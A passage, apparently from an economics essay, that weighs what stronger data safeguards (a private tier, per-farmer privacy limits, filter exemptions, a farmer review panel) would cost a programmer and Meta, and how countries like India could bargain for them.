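| Meta's gain if all the data is worth $30 | $26.20 | $20.96 | $17.07 |
| Meta's gain if all the data is worth $4 | $0.20 | $4.39 | $0.49 |

At present prices, asking the farmers properly would leave the programmer slightly worse off than closing the app, so the defenders' warning would come true. If the private tier were affordable, the same safeguards would cost her an extra $1.74 a month, and every farmer would have a real choice. The private tier's price matters so much because each of the other data safeguards moves conversations into that tier.

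Meta would add a limit on *ε* for each farmer across all its models, exempt common pest and crop names in a few languages from the filters, and pay a panel of farmers to judge how its models handle debt and pesticides. An outside committee would test the filters every year. The farmers would still receive none of the discount in cash, and a model could still learn what most of them have in common.

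Meta has little reason to offer all this voluntarily. If the data is worth $30, the package would cost it about $9 a month for each contributor like the programmer, plus whatever it lost when richer customers moved to the cheaper tier. If a small, poor country acted alone in demanding the package, Meta might withdraw the contributor tier there. India would have much more bargaining power, as would a group of African countries that agreed on the same terms.
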